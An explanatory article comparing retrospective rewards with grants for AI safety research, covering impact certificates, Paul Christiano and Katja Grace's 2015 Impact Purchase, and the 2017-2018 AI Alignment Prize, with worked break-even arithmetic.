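# Retrospective rewards for AI safety work, compared with grants

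## Paying before the work and paying after it

AI safety is technical research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Philanthropists pay for much of it, usually through grants. A researcher or an organisation proposes a project, and the funder forecasts its value and pays before the work starts. If the project fails, the funder bears the loss.

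A funder can also wait until the work is done, judge what it achieved and then pay. This is a retrospective reward, which many writers call "retroactive funding". Writers on innovation policy make a similar distinction between push and pull funding. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reviewed the evidence on prizes on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It describes push funding as money towards an innovator's costs whether or not a successful product results, and pull funding as a guaranteed reward for an achievement that meets certain criteria. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, a 2026 entry in an essay contest, says that the vast majority of philanthropic money is push funding.

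The main argument for paying after the work is that finished work is easier to judge than a proposal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument for impact certificates in 2015. In *Donate Retroactively*, Austin Chen, writing as akrolsmir, points out that many projects never get off the ground, and that many others do what they promised without having the effect their founders hoped for. A funder who pays afterwards avoids paying for either kind. Chen gives as examples his own donations of $10,000 to VaccinateCA and $10,000 to Michael Trazzi for the salary and costs of filming a documentary on the Californian AI bill SB 1047. In July 2026 Delaney added, in *AI safety prizes*, that applicants often know things about their own chances that they cannot credibly show to a grant-maker.

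Chen also concedes that people often need money before they can start. He would reduce grants' share of funding from about 95% to 70%, though he says he made up both numbers.

### Four features

Retrospective rewards can differ in almost everything except the timing of the payment. Four features matter most for what a scheme can do.

Retrospective rewards differ in whether the funder announced them before the work began. An inducement prize is a retrospective reward that the funder announces in advance, stating the problem and how the judges will decide. A recognition award goes to someone who had no particular reason to expect it while doing the work. Route Fifty's *Want to Solve Society's Most Urgent Problems?* (2020) classes the Nobel Prizes as recognition awards, describing them as a tribute to outstanding contributions and not an incentive to pursue a particular line of inquiry. Usage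 varies (Rethink Priorities found no universally agreed typology of prizes), and some awards fall between the two, because people who hope for a yearly award already know that it exists and what kind of work it tends to reward.

Setting criteria for a prize is also difficult in AI safety, because few of the field's goals can be reduced to a number. When Netflix offered a million dollars for an algorithm that better predicted customers' film ratings, it measured improvement as the reduction in error on a test set, so any team could work out how close it was to winning. Delaney warns that if a funder writes exact criteria for a vague goal, competitors will satisfy the wording and miss the purpose. A panel of experts avoids that problem, but competitors then have to guess what the panel will like. *Pulling on AI safety with money* recounts a contest by XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large technology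 prizes, in which several teams passed the objective tests but failed the subjective judging. XPRIZE awarded no grand prize, and the teams were furious.

Grants and prizes also differ in who bears the cost if the work fails. The funder bears it under a grant, while under a prize it falls on the researcher, or on whoever lent or gave the researcher money to live on. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), the economist Philip Brookins noted that losing contestants have already spent time and materials, and asked whether this might put people off entering. He suggested subsidising or reimbursing more contestants.

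A funder can combine payment before the work with payment after it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea, and the clockmaker John Harrison eventually solved the problem. According to Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, the size of the prize drew Harrison in, but research grants from the Board of Longitude kept him going for many years. Astronomers who favoured a rival method had gained the upper hand on the Board, and it never gave him the prize itself, so he had good reason to want another way to collect the money.

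The last feature is whether the researcher can sell the claim to the reward. An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a piece of work. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, a person or organisation that has finished some useful work sells the certificate. The buyer may then claim the credit, and the seller must acknowledge the sale. The retro funder is the person or fund that pays for the finished work, and the expectation of that payment gives a certificate its value.

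In an impact market, certificates can be traded, so investors can buy shares in a project before it starts and the researcher has money to live on. The investors collect if a retro funder later pays and lose their stake if nobody does, so they take on the risk that a grant-maker would otherwise bear. A social impact bond, in which a government or donor promises to repay investors according to results, is a similar but older and more formal arrangement.

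### What a reward has to be worth

Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has a one in four chance of succeeding. A funder could make a $20,000 grant in advance. How large would a retrospective reward have to be?

A researcher who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average outcome. If she spends $20,000 on a project with a one-in-four chance of earning a reward, she breaks even on average when the reward is $80,000. A funder who instead made four $20,000 grants for such projects would also spend $80,000 and could expect one success, so the two methods cost the same on average.

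Next, suppose the payment comes a year after she spends the money. If she discounts at 10% a year, because she could have earned that much elsewhere or has to borrow at that rate, she needs $88,000. Finally, suppose she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the funder will pay even if she succeeds. The funder might lose interest, run out of money or judge the work differently from her. Now she needs $176,000. In general the break-even reward is

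$$R = \frac{C(1+r)^t}{p\,q}$$

where $C$ is the cost of the work, $r$ the yearly discount rate, $t$ the delay in years, $p$ the chance of success and $q$ the chance that the funder pays for a success.

The delay costs the funder nothing if the funder's money also grows at 10%, because the $80,000 that would have gone on four grants becomes $88,000 by the time the reward is due. Delaney argues that a funder with very high investment returns should much prefer to pay late, and that the gain could easily exceed a factor of two. A commenter on the post objected that this works only if the funder expects better returns than the researcher does, and the arithmetic supports this. If money doubles in a year for the funder alone, the researcher still accepts $88,000 and the funder keeps the other $72,000. If it doubles for both of them, she needs $160,000 and the funder saves nothing. For a researcher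 without savings, it seems at least as likely that her rate is higher than the funder's. If she has to borrow at 30%, she needs $104,000.

Doubt about payment is more expensive. If the researcher is right that the funder pays only half the time, the funder's average bill per success is still $88,000. But if the funder always intended to pay and she had no way of knowing it, every success costs $176,000, twice what a funder she trusted would have paid. This is why the National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) says that even the best-designed contest is futile unless the sponsor can guarantee the money when someone wins, and suggests holding it in an endowment until then. AI safety has its own reason to worry about payment. In a reply under *Retroactive funding for alignment*, a member of the team behind Impact Markets said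 they had spent about two years trying to start a retroactive funding scheme, and could find no retroactive funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

Real researchers are also averse to risk, which can outweigh all the other factors. A researcher with $50,000 in savings who values each doubling of her wealth equally (logarithmic utility, a common way for economists to model caution) would need a reward of about $201,000 to take on the project, even if payment were immediate and certain once she succeeded. With savings of $25,000 she would need about $3.1 million, because failure would leave her with $5,000. No sensible funder would offer that much, so people in her position have to choose between a grant and an investor.

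Rewards, however, sort researchers by their chances of success in a way that grants can't. If a project costs $20,000 and the reward is $80,000, a researcher who privately knows that her chance is one in two expects to collect $40,000, so she goes ahead. One who knows that his chance is one in ten expects $8,000 and stays away. A grant-maker reading their two proposals might well fund both. But overconfident people will enter too, because the sorting depends on how well researchers know their own chances.

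The example also shows why it matters whether a funder pays what the work was worth or what it cost. A fund that reimburses successful projects for their expenses would pay this researcher $20,000 a quarter of the time, or $5,000 on average, so she would lose an average of $15,000 by relying on it. Reimbursing costs can encourage people to start work that they are nearly sure will succeed, such as a project that only needs to begin before the paperwork clears, but it gives them no reason to attempt work that will probably fail.

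This calculation assumes only one researcher. If a second team with the same chances enters, and a coin toss decides the winner when both succeed, each team's chance of winning drops from 25% to about 22% and the break-even reward rises to roughly $91,000. The National Research Council warns that a prize much larger than the cost of competing can attract too many contestants, and that such a large prize makes sense only when the sponsor believes many very different approaches might work.

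### Rewards that nobody expected

Now suppose the funder announces nothing, finds the successful project a year later and sends the researcher $88,000. She had already spent her $20,000 and risked the project failing. This payment did not lead her to do the work, because nobody knew about it when she decided.

A payment's counterfactual effect is the difference it makes to what would otherwise have happened. An unexpected reward has no counterfactual effect on the work it pays for. People may reasonably give such awards simply because they think the recipient deserves the money. But if an award is meant to lead to more AI safety work, it can do so in only two other ways.

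A recognition award may pay for the recipient's next project. akrolsmir likes this use, arguing that past success is the best predictor of success and that people who have done good work should be free to choose what they do next. An award used this way is very close to a grant without conditions. The funder is still predicting what the recipient will do, with the finished work as evidence. The award therefore does little if the recipient was not short of money. *Should grants fund EA projects retrospectively?*, a post from the effective altruism (EA) community, which is concerned with doing the most good per dollar or hour, gives the example of Mary, an imaginary star researcher who already works full time and has an assistant to deal with her email and groceries. Extra money can't really increase what she produces.

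Or the payment may change what other people expect. If people see that good work gets paid for, some will start work without funding. In terms of the formula, an unexpected award raises $q$ for everyone who hears of it. This changed the mind of the same post's author, who used to think it a mistake to fund finished projects because nobody can change the past.

The difficulty is how much it raises $q$. Suppose that after a few awards a researcher puts $q$, the chance that a successful project will receive one, at 10%. If her project has a 25% chance of success, an $80,000 award is worth $2,000 to her in advance, against a cost of $20,000. That changes the decision only for someone who was already within $2,000 of going ahead. One commenter on the post calls the incentive wide but weak, and adds that the benefits start only once the practice is common, while the early funders bear the cost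 of establishing it. Another commenter says that researchers' belief in future awards depends on their hearing about the payments, trusting the funder to keep making them, and expecting more money in future than there is now.

The two routes can conflict. The post recommends leaving out people like Mary and deducting any funding a project has already received, so a $5,000 project that has already received $4,000 gets at most $1,000. This puts the money where it is most needed, but researchers who have a salary, or who might find a grant elsewhere, can then expect little for doing well, which weakens the general promise that good work will be paid for.

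A recognition award can become something like an inducement prize if it is given repeatedly. Windham's example is the Malcolm Baldrige awards, which the US Congress set up in 1987 to honour companies for the quality of their management. The awards carry no cash, yet many companies improved their quality programmes in the hope of being considered.

A reward announced in advance may have caused the work, but, as Delaney notes, the winner of a prize might have done the same work anyway.

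### Remaining terms, and the cases

Regranting and the S-process are both ways of making grants. In regranting, a donor gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants on the donor's behalf. It has a retrospective element when the donor gives larger budgets to people whose earlier grants turned out well, as *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recommends. The S-process combines several evaluators' estimates of what each extra dollar to a project is worth. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the developers of the S-process built it for the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the new platform Lightcone Commons uses it for a first round of about $20 million in grants.

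The cases below are the main attempts to pay for AI safety work afterwards, including some that never found a retro funder. The Impact Purchase of 2015 bought certificates for finished work. The AI Alignment Prize rewarded published writing, and a series of contests between 2022 and 2025 set their questions in advance. AI Safety Impact Markets and Manifund both tried to attract backers who would pick projects early in the hope of later reward or recognition. Grant funds have sometimes paid for finished work too, usually with less publicity, and they make a useful comparison because the same people were choosing between the two methods. The last cases are awards for averting catastrophes and proposals to pay researchers once the world has survived the arrival of advanced AI, where the delay $t$ and the uncertainty about $q$ are largest.

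These attempts are worth comparing because they differ on all four features. Economic research on prizes in other fields adds comparisons with people and topics that received no prize, which a handful of small schemes can't provide.

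## Impact certificates and the Impact Purchase of 2015

Paul Christiano set out the idea of impact certificates in November 2014. The following year he and Katja Grace, a researcher who ran the AI Impacts website, tested it with the Impact Purchase, which offered $10,000 for work that people had already finished. The scheme covered effective altruism in general and mostly bought work like blog posts and community organising. It is relevant to AI safety because Christiano later applied the same idea to alignment research, and because Manifund's later rounds also use certificates.

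### How a certificate works

*Certificates of impact* (Christiano, 2014) proposes that anyone who has done some good can publicly declare that they own the certificate for it, for example in a line at the foot of a blog post. The certificate is valid if whoever did the work issued it and no other certificate exists for the same work. The owner can then sell it whole or in parts. A team has to agree how to divide its certificate, as business partners divide profits. Buyers have to trust the issuer on all of this, much as a grant-maker has to trust a grantee.

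The rest of the system depends on a convention that owning the certificate for a good deed is equivalent to having done the deed. A philanthropist who would spend $100 to bring about some good should therefore be just as willing to spend $100 on the certificate after somebody else has brought it about. In the comments under *Certificates of impact*, a reader asked why anyone should prefer a world in which they owned more certificates. A defender of the proposal answered that certificates are a way to keep track of who caused what, and that the argument was only that the results would be good if people adopted the system.

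Christiano's main example is a malaria vaccine. Investors fund its development, and if it succeeds, the developers issue a certificate and share it among the investors. A philanthropist who cares about malaria then buys the certificate for up to what, in hindsight, she would have paid to develop the vaccine herself. An investor could also buy a researcher's certificate early and hold it for resale, or lend the researcher money against a future sale. Christiano was especially fond of a version for universities. A research group would employ people in return for a share of their certificates and sell these to funding agencies, which would no longer have to predict which research will succeed.

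Under this scheme, a grant is a purchase of the certificate before the work is done, and a prize is a purchase afterwards. A funder can also buy part of the certificate at a discount to get the project started, and more of it once the results are in.

Suppose certificates for a certain amount of good sell for $1,000. Anyone who does that much good for $600 can sell the certificate for a $400 profit. A donor whose usual charity needs $1,500 to do as much good should buy a certificate instead and save $500. Christiano argues that if everyone who valued this kind of good used the system, such trades would push the price to the marginal cost, meaning the cost of producing the most expensive unit that still sells.

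He also points out that people who could have done the good very cheaply still receive close to the full $1,000. His example is a group of high-energy physicists whose ordinary work happens to advance cosmology. Funders of cosmology would be paying them for results they would have produced anyway, and this problem would be worst for the first funders to use certificates. Christiano guessed that many cheap opportunities to do good were going to waste, and that getting people to take them mattered more than the money lost this way.

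### Why buy only finished work

The Impact Purchase took no proposals. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Projections vs. Evaluations*, argued that a funder who waits until the work is done doesn't have to predict what a project will achieve or monitor whether the recipient follows the plan. People who want money have to do good work rather than be good at fundraising. The evaluations also produce information about what worked.

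Ben Kuhn, who sold a blog post in the scheme, compared it to buying a shirt. A customer picks from the shirts in the shop, whereas a philanthropist usually pays for a shirt before anyone has made it. A customer who buys a finished shirt loses nothing if the tailor runs out of cloth, and the tailor has more reason to finish. Kuhn thought it was more important that shirts are much easier to choose between once they exist. In *Why certificates?* (2015), Christiano and Grace similarly compare it to buying a car instead of a share in the car manufacturer.

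*The case for impact purchase*, a later forum post, adds that applicants could sell finished work at any time, without waiting for a grant round. Its author typically waited a few months for a suitable round to open, then about two more for a decision.

With retrospective funding, someone still has to cover a project's costs before it is rewarded. Christiano and Grace accepted that large projects often can't start unless a big funder predicts that they will succeed. They suggested that people could start with small projects and expand the ones that did well, pay for the work themselves, or find an interested philanthropist. This is reasonable advice for someone writing a blog post in the evenings, but it doesn't help much with a project that costs $20,000. The Impact Purchase planned to spend only $10,000 in a year.

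### The seller's asking price

Once the work is done, a seller who cares only about money would accept any payment, so the buyer can't learn anything about the work from her minimum price. A seller who cares about doing good has to consider whether the buyer would otherwise spend the money on something better. To spare sellers this calculation, Christiano and Grace asked each one to name the smallest sum for which she would be willing to undo the good her project had done.

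Donations are the simplest case to price. Suppose someone gave $1,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. If a buyer paid her $1,000 and the good from her donation vanished, she could donate again and be back where she started. So she should ask for about $1,000, and Christiano told a prospective seller that he would be incredulous at a much lower price. Similarly, if a blogger would need 20 hours to do as much good as her post did, she should ask for the full value of 20 hours. People often do altruistic work for less than their time is worth because they want the work to exist, but a seller who is giving up the good has no reason to offer that discount.

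In *Losing a certificate*, Christiano and Grace (2015) connect this rule to the price argument above. If sellers treat a sale as undoing the good, the price of a certificate can match both the marginal cost of the good and what the marginal donor will pay for it. They also concede that in some sense a person who cares only about consequences should accept any offer. But a very low offer may be a sign that she should return the money, presumably because a buyer who can get so much good for so little would use the money better than she would.

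Nobody could check whether sellers followed the rule, and buyers couldn't make the public give them the credit. Kuhn expected that people might still give him nearly all the credit for his post. He thought the buyers were really paying to encourage him to do more work they would want to buy. He saw the public notice that they owned half the post mainly as a way to stop him from selling more than 100% of it.

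### The purchases

Christiano and Grace planned ten rounds of $1,000 over 2015, and sellers could offer up to about half of a project. By the first deadline, on 25 March, they had eight submissions, including research, translation, teaching, mentoring and a $100 donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. They declined to evaluate three because they could not separate the seller's contribution from other people's or could not judge the value in the time they had. They bought parts of two others, Kuhn's review of the evidence on whether donation matching works and Oliver Habryka's organisation of parties to celebrate the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction with many readers in the community.

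According to *Impact purchase round 2*, there were twelve submissions by the April deadline, and the $1,000 bought a seventieth of Ryan Carey and Brayden McLean's work in founding EA Melbourne, a local effective altruism group. Two outside buyers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and a forum user called Larks, joined in round 3. They bought partly from the original sellers and partly from the organisers.

| Round | Buyer | What they bought | Paid | Implied price of the whole |
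|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organisers | Half of Kuhn's review | $600 | $1,200 |
| 1 | The organisers | 3% of Habryka's party organising | $400 | about $13,300 |
| 2 | The organisers | 1/70 of the founding of EA Melbourne | $1,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | The organisers | Another 1/70 of EA Melbourne | $1,700 | $119,000 |
| 3 | Larks | 9.9% of the party organising, including the organisers' 3% | $1,000 | about $10,100 |
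| 3 | Cotton-Barratt | A third of Kuhn's review, from the organisers | $400 | $1,200 |
| 3 | Cotton-Barratt | 0.4% of EA Melbourne | $200 | $50,000 |

The $119,000 valuation of EA Melbourne was calculated from the price of a fraction of it, and nobody paid or offered that amount for the whole. Another buyer in the same round paid at less than half that rate. The founders could not sell everything to the organisers, who were the higher bidder, because the organisers had only $1,700 to spend (their $1,000 budget plus $700 from reselling older certificates).

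The organisers hoped that the prices would guide people. After round 1 they wrote that, if everything was working, $1,200 would buy an investigation as good as Kuhn's, and someone who produced one could expect to sell it for that price. Kuhn was more cautious, noting that with so few sellers the organisers were paying almost double what the same impact would have cost through the charities ranked highest by the evaluator GiveWell.

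Christiano and Grace also made purchases in the next two rounds, and *Rounds 1 – 5* (2015) lists translation and outreach among the kinds of work they bought. By mid-December they had spent $5,000, half of what they had planned. They decided to spend the other $5,000 in a final round, with a deadline of 20 December.

### Estimating what the work was worth

The organisers compared projects by estimating how many dollars in donations from effective altruists each had stimulated. They needed only the ratios between these estimates, and were not offering to pay the estimated amounts.

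For Kuhn's review, they guessed that effective altruists and related groups moved about $500,000 a year through matching drives, and that a full understanding of donation matching would improve the results by $6,000 a year. They counted the review as a thirtieth of a full understanding and assumed it would be useful for three years:

$$\frac{\$6{,}000 \times 3}{30} = \$600$$

They valued the parties at $15 per guest for 1,300 guests and gave Habryka a quarter of the credit, which comes to $4,875. They rounded this up to $5,000. For EA Melbourne, they estimated that the city's whole community had an effect worth around $100,000 a year and expected it to last at least five years. They gave the formal group 10% of the credit and settled on $70,000.

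In each case the work was finished but most of its effects were still to come. The organisers could judge the quality of Kuhn's finished review, but they had to predict how many people would use it over the next three years. Paying afterwards removes only the uncertainty resolved by the time of payment. The organisers expected their estimate for another group, EA Madison, to rise if they waited, because they preferred to buy once the impact was easier to assess. Waiting gives the buyer better evidence, but it delays payment to the seller, who would rather have the money now.

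Some of the estimates were barely serious. The organisers valued a 90-minute computer science session for 25 young children at about $5, using a calculation that began with the whole American budget for science, and called the result ridiculous. More seriously, they found it hard to make evaluations accurate enough to be meaningful without spending more time than such small purchases justified, since a careful evaluation of a $600 purchase can easily cost more than $600.

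The buyers also disagreed about research. João Fabiano offered a chapter of his doctoral thesis on moral enhancement and the complexity of value, a subject close to AI alignment. Larks thought it had quite high value, based on an estimate of how long the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would take to produce something similar and what its researchers cost. The organisers were too uncertain about the content to make a detailed estimate, and thought it very unlikely that they would value the chapter more than its author did. A market is supposed to benefit from such disagreement, since one enthusiastic buyer is enough for a sale, but Larks thought the parties were a better deal, and nobody bought the chapter in round 3.

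### Work done by several people

The asking-price rule can make a buyer pay more than once for the same good when several people were each essential to it. A commenter on the announcement said that Harvard's effective altruism group would probably have died if any one of several people had not acted. Suppose two people were each essential to a group that did $10,000 worth of good. If either contribution were undone, all of that good would be lost, so under the rule each person should ask for $10,000. A buyer who paid both would pay $20,000 for $10,000 worth of good.

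Christiano and Grace at first said that they didn't expect to fund collaborative projects, but they soon found that they couldn't tell which projects were collaborative, because almost everything on offer was a step towards something that other people would finish. From round 2 they allowed people to sell a contribution to a joint project. In their example, they might pay $10 for a cake but only $2 to whoever provided the ingredients and $3 to whoever provided the labour. The separate payments added up to less than the full price because the buyers couldn't tell how to divide the credit. A group could get the full price only if its members agreed unanimously on how to share the certificate or the money.

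They also said that they probably wouldn't buy work that someone had been paid to do. When Cotton-Barratt asked whether such work belonged to the employer, they answered that neither side could sell it alone unless the two had agreed on this in advance, since employees often accept a job partly for the good it does. Charities had the same problem with their donors. These answers are sensible for a small trial, but they exclude most full-time researchers. To use certificates widely for AI safety, funders would have to get employers, staff and earlier donors to agree on shares before the work began.

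### Why the last round gave up on honest prices

At first the organisers ran a truthful auction, in which a seller does best by stating her real minimum price, because her asking price affects only whether she sells, not how much she receives. Suppose the auction would pay $1,200 for a post. An author whose real minimum is $900 gets $1,200 if she asks for $900, but sells nothing if she asks for $1,500 in the hope of more. An author whose real minimum is $1,400 and who asks for $1,000 to be sure of a sale gets $1,200 for something she would rather have kept.

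The argument holds for a single auction, but the Impact Purchase held a series of auctions and reconsidered unsold projects in each round. A seller who was turned down for asking too much lost only a month, and an honest seller might sell too early. EA Melbourne's founders received $1,000 for a seventieth of their work in one round and $1,700 for the same fraction in the next. They lost little because they still owned most of it, but anyone who had sold all they were allowed to in the earlier round would have missed the 70% higher price. Once there were several buyers, a seller could also hold out for a more generous one.

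In December the organisers dropped the design. They said it had made the process much more expensive for themselves and the sellers, and that the incentives would never have been great in a changing process with more than one buyer. In the final round a seller submitted one sentence, an optional link and a price. Either side could haggle, and sellers weren't bound by their offers. The organisers recommended that people submit blog posts with a "high-ball estimate" of their value.

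One reader asked why the organizers were hurrying to spend the remaining money instead of carrying it over into 2016. They answered that few new applicants came each month unless the organizers tried to attract them, that they wanted to save time, and that they had never announced a 2016 budget, so nobody could tell whether the carried-over money was really extra.

That answer also shows how weak the incentive was. Another commenter had warned at the start that each payment was small compared with the cost of starting anything, so the scheme might only reward projects that would have happened anyway. Christiano and Grace replied that they largely expected this, since some of the work they were buying dated from 2014. In round 2, twelve submissions competed for $1,000, an average of about $83 each. In *The effect of purchasing a certificate* (2015), Christiano and Grace argued that a small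 and imperfect system could still grow into a significant source of funding. Kuhn had pointed out in the spring that if the programme stopped at the end of the year and no other buyer appeared, the incentives would disappear.

### Certificates as something people hold

A commenter on *Certificates of Impact*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, objected to Christiano's price argument. When the price of bread rises, bakers make more because people eat the bread that already exists. Certificates are never used up, so if their price rises, people who own old ones sell those first, and the extra money reaches them before it reaches anyone doing new work. The commenter thought certificates were closer to money, whose value depends on people's willingness to hold it. If buyers discovered that many certificates were false, holders might all sell at once, as people get rid of a currency during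 hyperinflation, and charities counting on selling certificates would be unable to cover their costs. The commenter said something like this sell-off had already happened to carbon credits, and suggested that certificates expire after a year, or that people who buy them to keep lose the right to resell them, which would make a purchase much more like a grant.

A defender of the proposal replied that anyone who can do good for less than the going price still profits by doing it, whether or not the buyer keeps the certificate. The defender also argued that philanthropists should buy old certificates first if they are cheaper than new work, and that a philanthropist left with a certificate she can't sell is in the same position as someone who made a grant, because "the money is gone, but the good is done."

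The reply is convincing about the philanthropist but not about people who are still working. A researcher who has spent her savings expecting a sale gets nothing if the market collapses before she finishes, and neither does an investor who paid her living costs. In the break-even formula, a loss of confidence lowers $q$, the chance of payment, for everyone whose work isn't yet sold. The Impact Purchase also gives a small example of money going to holders. When Cotton-Barratt paid $400 for a third of Kuhn's review, Kuhn received none of it. The organisers spent the $400 on EA Melbourne in the same round, so it did reach new sellers, but an ordinary investor could have kept it.

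Cotton-Barratt himself doubted that anyone would want certificates from 80 years ago. The reply was that the original funder would usually be happy to keep them. Another commenter imagined buying certificates when he was young and idealistic and selling them when he was old and cynical. The buyer would think they were funding the original project, but the money would go to him.

Some years later, when digital artworks had begun to sell as tokens on a blockchain, a commenter proposed a rule to prevent people from profiting by reselling certificates. Anyone could take over a certificate by paying more than its last price. The previous owner would get her money back and the creator would keep the difference. If a post sold for 1 unit of the cryptocurrency ether, then for 1.1 and then for 10, its author would end up with all 10. Another commenter pointed out that investors would then have no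 financial reason to look for undervalued work, and that the price could never fall if the work turned out to be worthless. Speculators who trade on fashion are a nuisance, but nobody would take on the researcher's risk without some prospect of profit.

### A grant as an advance

In August 2017 Christiano applied certificates directly to AI alignment, this time starting with a grant. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered about $120,000 that year for independent alignment research, usually at $10,000 a month for one to twelve months. Researchers could treat the money as an ordinary grant or as an advance on certificates. If they treated it as an advance, Christiano would tell them at the end how much he would have been willing to pay for the work in hindsight. They could then sell him up to half of it at that valuation and carry on.

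In his example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months. He values her output at $300,000 and she sells him 30% of it, so she gets $90,000 and continues for another six months. The original $60,000 then counts as funding for the second period. If he had valued her output at only $100,000, the most she could have received was $50,000, less than the first contract paid. She might then decide not to renew, since she wouldn't have to choose until she had seen his valuation.

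The arrangement covers the researcher's living costs, which the Impact Purchase had left to the seller. If Alice's project fails, she has still been paid for six months, and Christiano bears the loss. If it goes very well, she receives more than a grant would have given her. But she has to rely on Christiano's judgement alone of what the work was worth, and he said his process would not be accountable to anyone else.

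Christiano had already allocated $70,000 in two rounds. He listed three grants from the preliminary round: $20,000 to Peter Scheyer and $10,000 each to Chris Pasek and Ryan Carey, who had sold part of EA Melbourne two years before. Christiano later noted on the offer that he was no longer making grants.

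## The AI Alignment Prize and prizes for published writing

In November 2017, three months after offering researchers advances on their certificates, Christiano also began funding the AI Alignment Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised it and announced it on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish their ideas. They ran four rounds in a little over a year, and Christiano gave the winners $60,000 in total.

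Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for technical, philosophical or strategic work on alignment, without setting a question. Entries could be any length, but they had to contain new ideas and be first published online by their author between 3 November and 31 December. Work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems was excluded. They said they would judge subjectively, with Christiano making the final decision, and that they might comment on early entries so that authors could improve them. People therefore knew about the money before they wrote, as they would with an inducement prize.

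### The four rounds

| Round | Entry period | Entries | Minimum pool | Paid | Awards | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | Over 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 6 | $5,000 |
| 2 | Jan–Apr 2018 | 37 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 5 | $5,000 |
| 3 | Apr–June 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 | $7,500 |
| 4 | July–Dec 2018 | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 4 | $7,500 (two) |

LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but the four payments it lists add up to $60,000.

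The organisers tripled the first pool because they received more and better entries than they had hoped, according to *Announcement* (cousin_it, 2018; cousin_it is Slepnev's username). Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) won $5,000 for *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which classifies the ways that optimising a proxy instead of the real goal can go wrong. The judges said that the problem was widely known but that breaking it down in this way seemed very valuable. Five others won $2,000 each, including Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, for proofs about agents that learn goals from each other, and John Maxwell, who had no affiliation. The judges disliked Maxwell's overall proposal for a friendly AI but paid him for the philosophical ideas around it.

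In the second round, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won $5,000 for a paper on how reinforcement learning systems can become misaligned. The judges praised its detail and rigor and the way it tied together much earlier work. Garrabrant won $4,000 for several posts, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute won $3,000, mainly for a post on what to do when human values are under-defined.

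Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave most of the third pool to Kosoy for *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*. They found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject, and said it explained her choice of problems concretely enough for people to disagree with her productively. They also gave Alexander Turner $2,500 for two posts on limiting an AI system's side effects, and were especially happy with the discussion that followed.

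Turner won again in the last round, receiving $7,500 for a method of penalising an AI system for changing what it could achieve in future. Abram Demski and Garrabrant shared another $7,500 for *Embedded Agency*, a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ryan Carey, who had received one of Christiano's grants the year before, and Wei Dai won $2,500 each. The organisers gave no reasons for these awards. In earlier rounds they had praised clear exposition and good discussion about as often as new results, but an entrant could learn this only by reading the previous winners.

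### Why the organisers stopped

Entries fell by two thirds between the second and third rounds. The organisers thought two and a half months might be too short, so they gave people until the end of the year for the fourth round and limited each person to one entry. They received ten entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote in *Announcement* that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work but wasn't worth continuing in its current form.

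One reader argued that the number of entries should level off on its own, because each entrant has a better chance when there are fewer rivals. The average payment per entry did rise, from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, but that was still not much for serious research. A reader who worked on LessWrong thought he would need about a month to produce an entry he could expect to win with. Christiano's grants in 2017 had usually paid $10,000 a month, whether or not the research succeeded. With a 40% chance of an award, the average award would have had to be $25,000 to match that, so anyone who could get such a grant had little reason to spend a month on the prize.

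Slepnev doubted that more money would help. He thought that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. He believed prestige was the stronger incentive, but that it falls when there are fewer entries, which shrinks the next round further. He had himself suggested cancelling the prize, mainly because he didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing and he had no good ideas for changing that.

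Readers had other explanations. One guessed that about 30 people had tried alignment research for the first time because of the prize, then lost heart when they saw how polished the winning entries were. Another suggested that people didn't want to compete with professionals who already had funding. A third wanted organisers to commit in advance to keep a prize going, arguing that people will only spend six months developing an idea if they are confident that someone will reward it. Mowshowitz and Slepnev never promised more than the next round. One reader had missed the last deadline and was planning to enter the next round when the organisers cancelled the prize.

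### What the prize changed

Some winners would have done the work anyway. After the second round, a reader questioned why the judges had given first prize to a 67-page paper that was already in progress. The third round opened in April 2018 and, under the rules in *Announcement*, also accepted posts published since 1 January. An author could therefore win for a post written before the organisers announced the round, in which case the prize was a recognition award.

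One reply evidently came from Christiano, since its writer said he would otherwise have kept the money. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and he argued that excluding work that would have happened anyway would not help with that. It would also push every winner to make it look as though the prize had made a difference. This defence depends on people expecting the payments to continue, but Christiano's prize ended less than a year later.

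There is better evidence that the prize led people to finish and publish ideas they already had. Garrabrant said that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had sat in his drafts for months, about 20% written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. He also said the prize got him to start writing in public, which led to his later posts. David Manheim then worked with him to turn the taxonomy into a formal paper. Kosoy said that without the prize she probably would not have written her research agenda, or would have written it much later. She explained that she is reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but felt that such work would be welcome as an entry for this prize.

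Garrabrant and Kosoy were already at MIRI and already had the ideas, so the prize only had to pay for the writing, and $C$ in the break-even formula was small. This would explain why a modest prize could work here and still fail to attract people who would have needed a month to produce something new.

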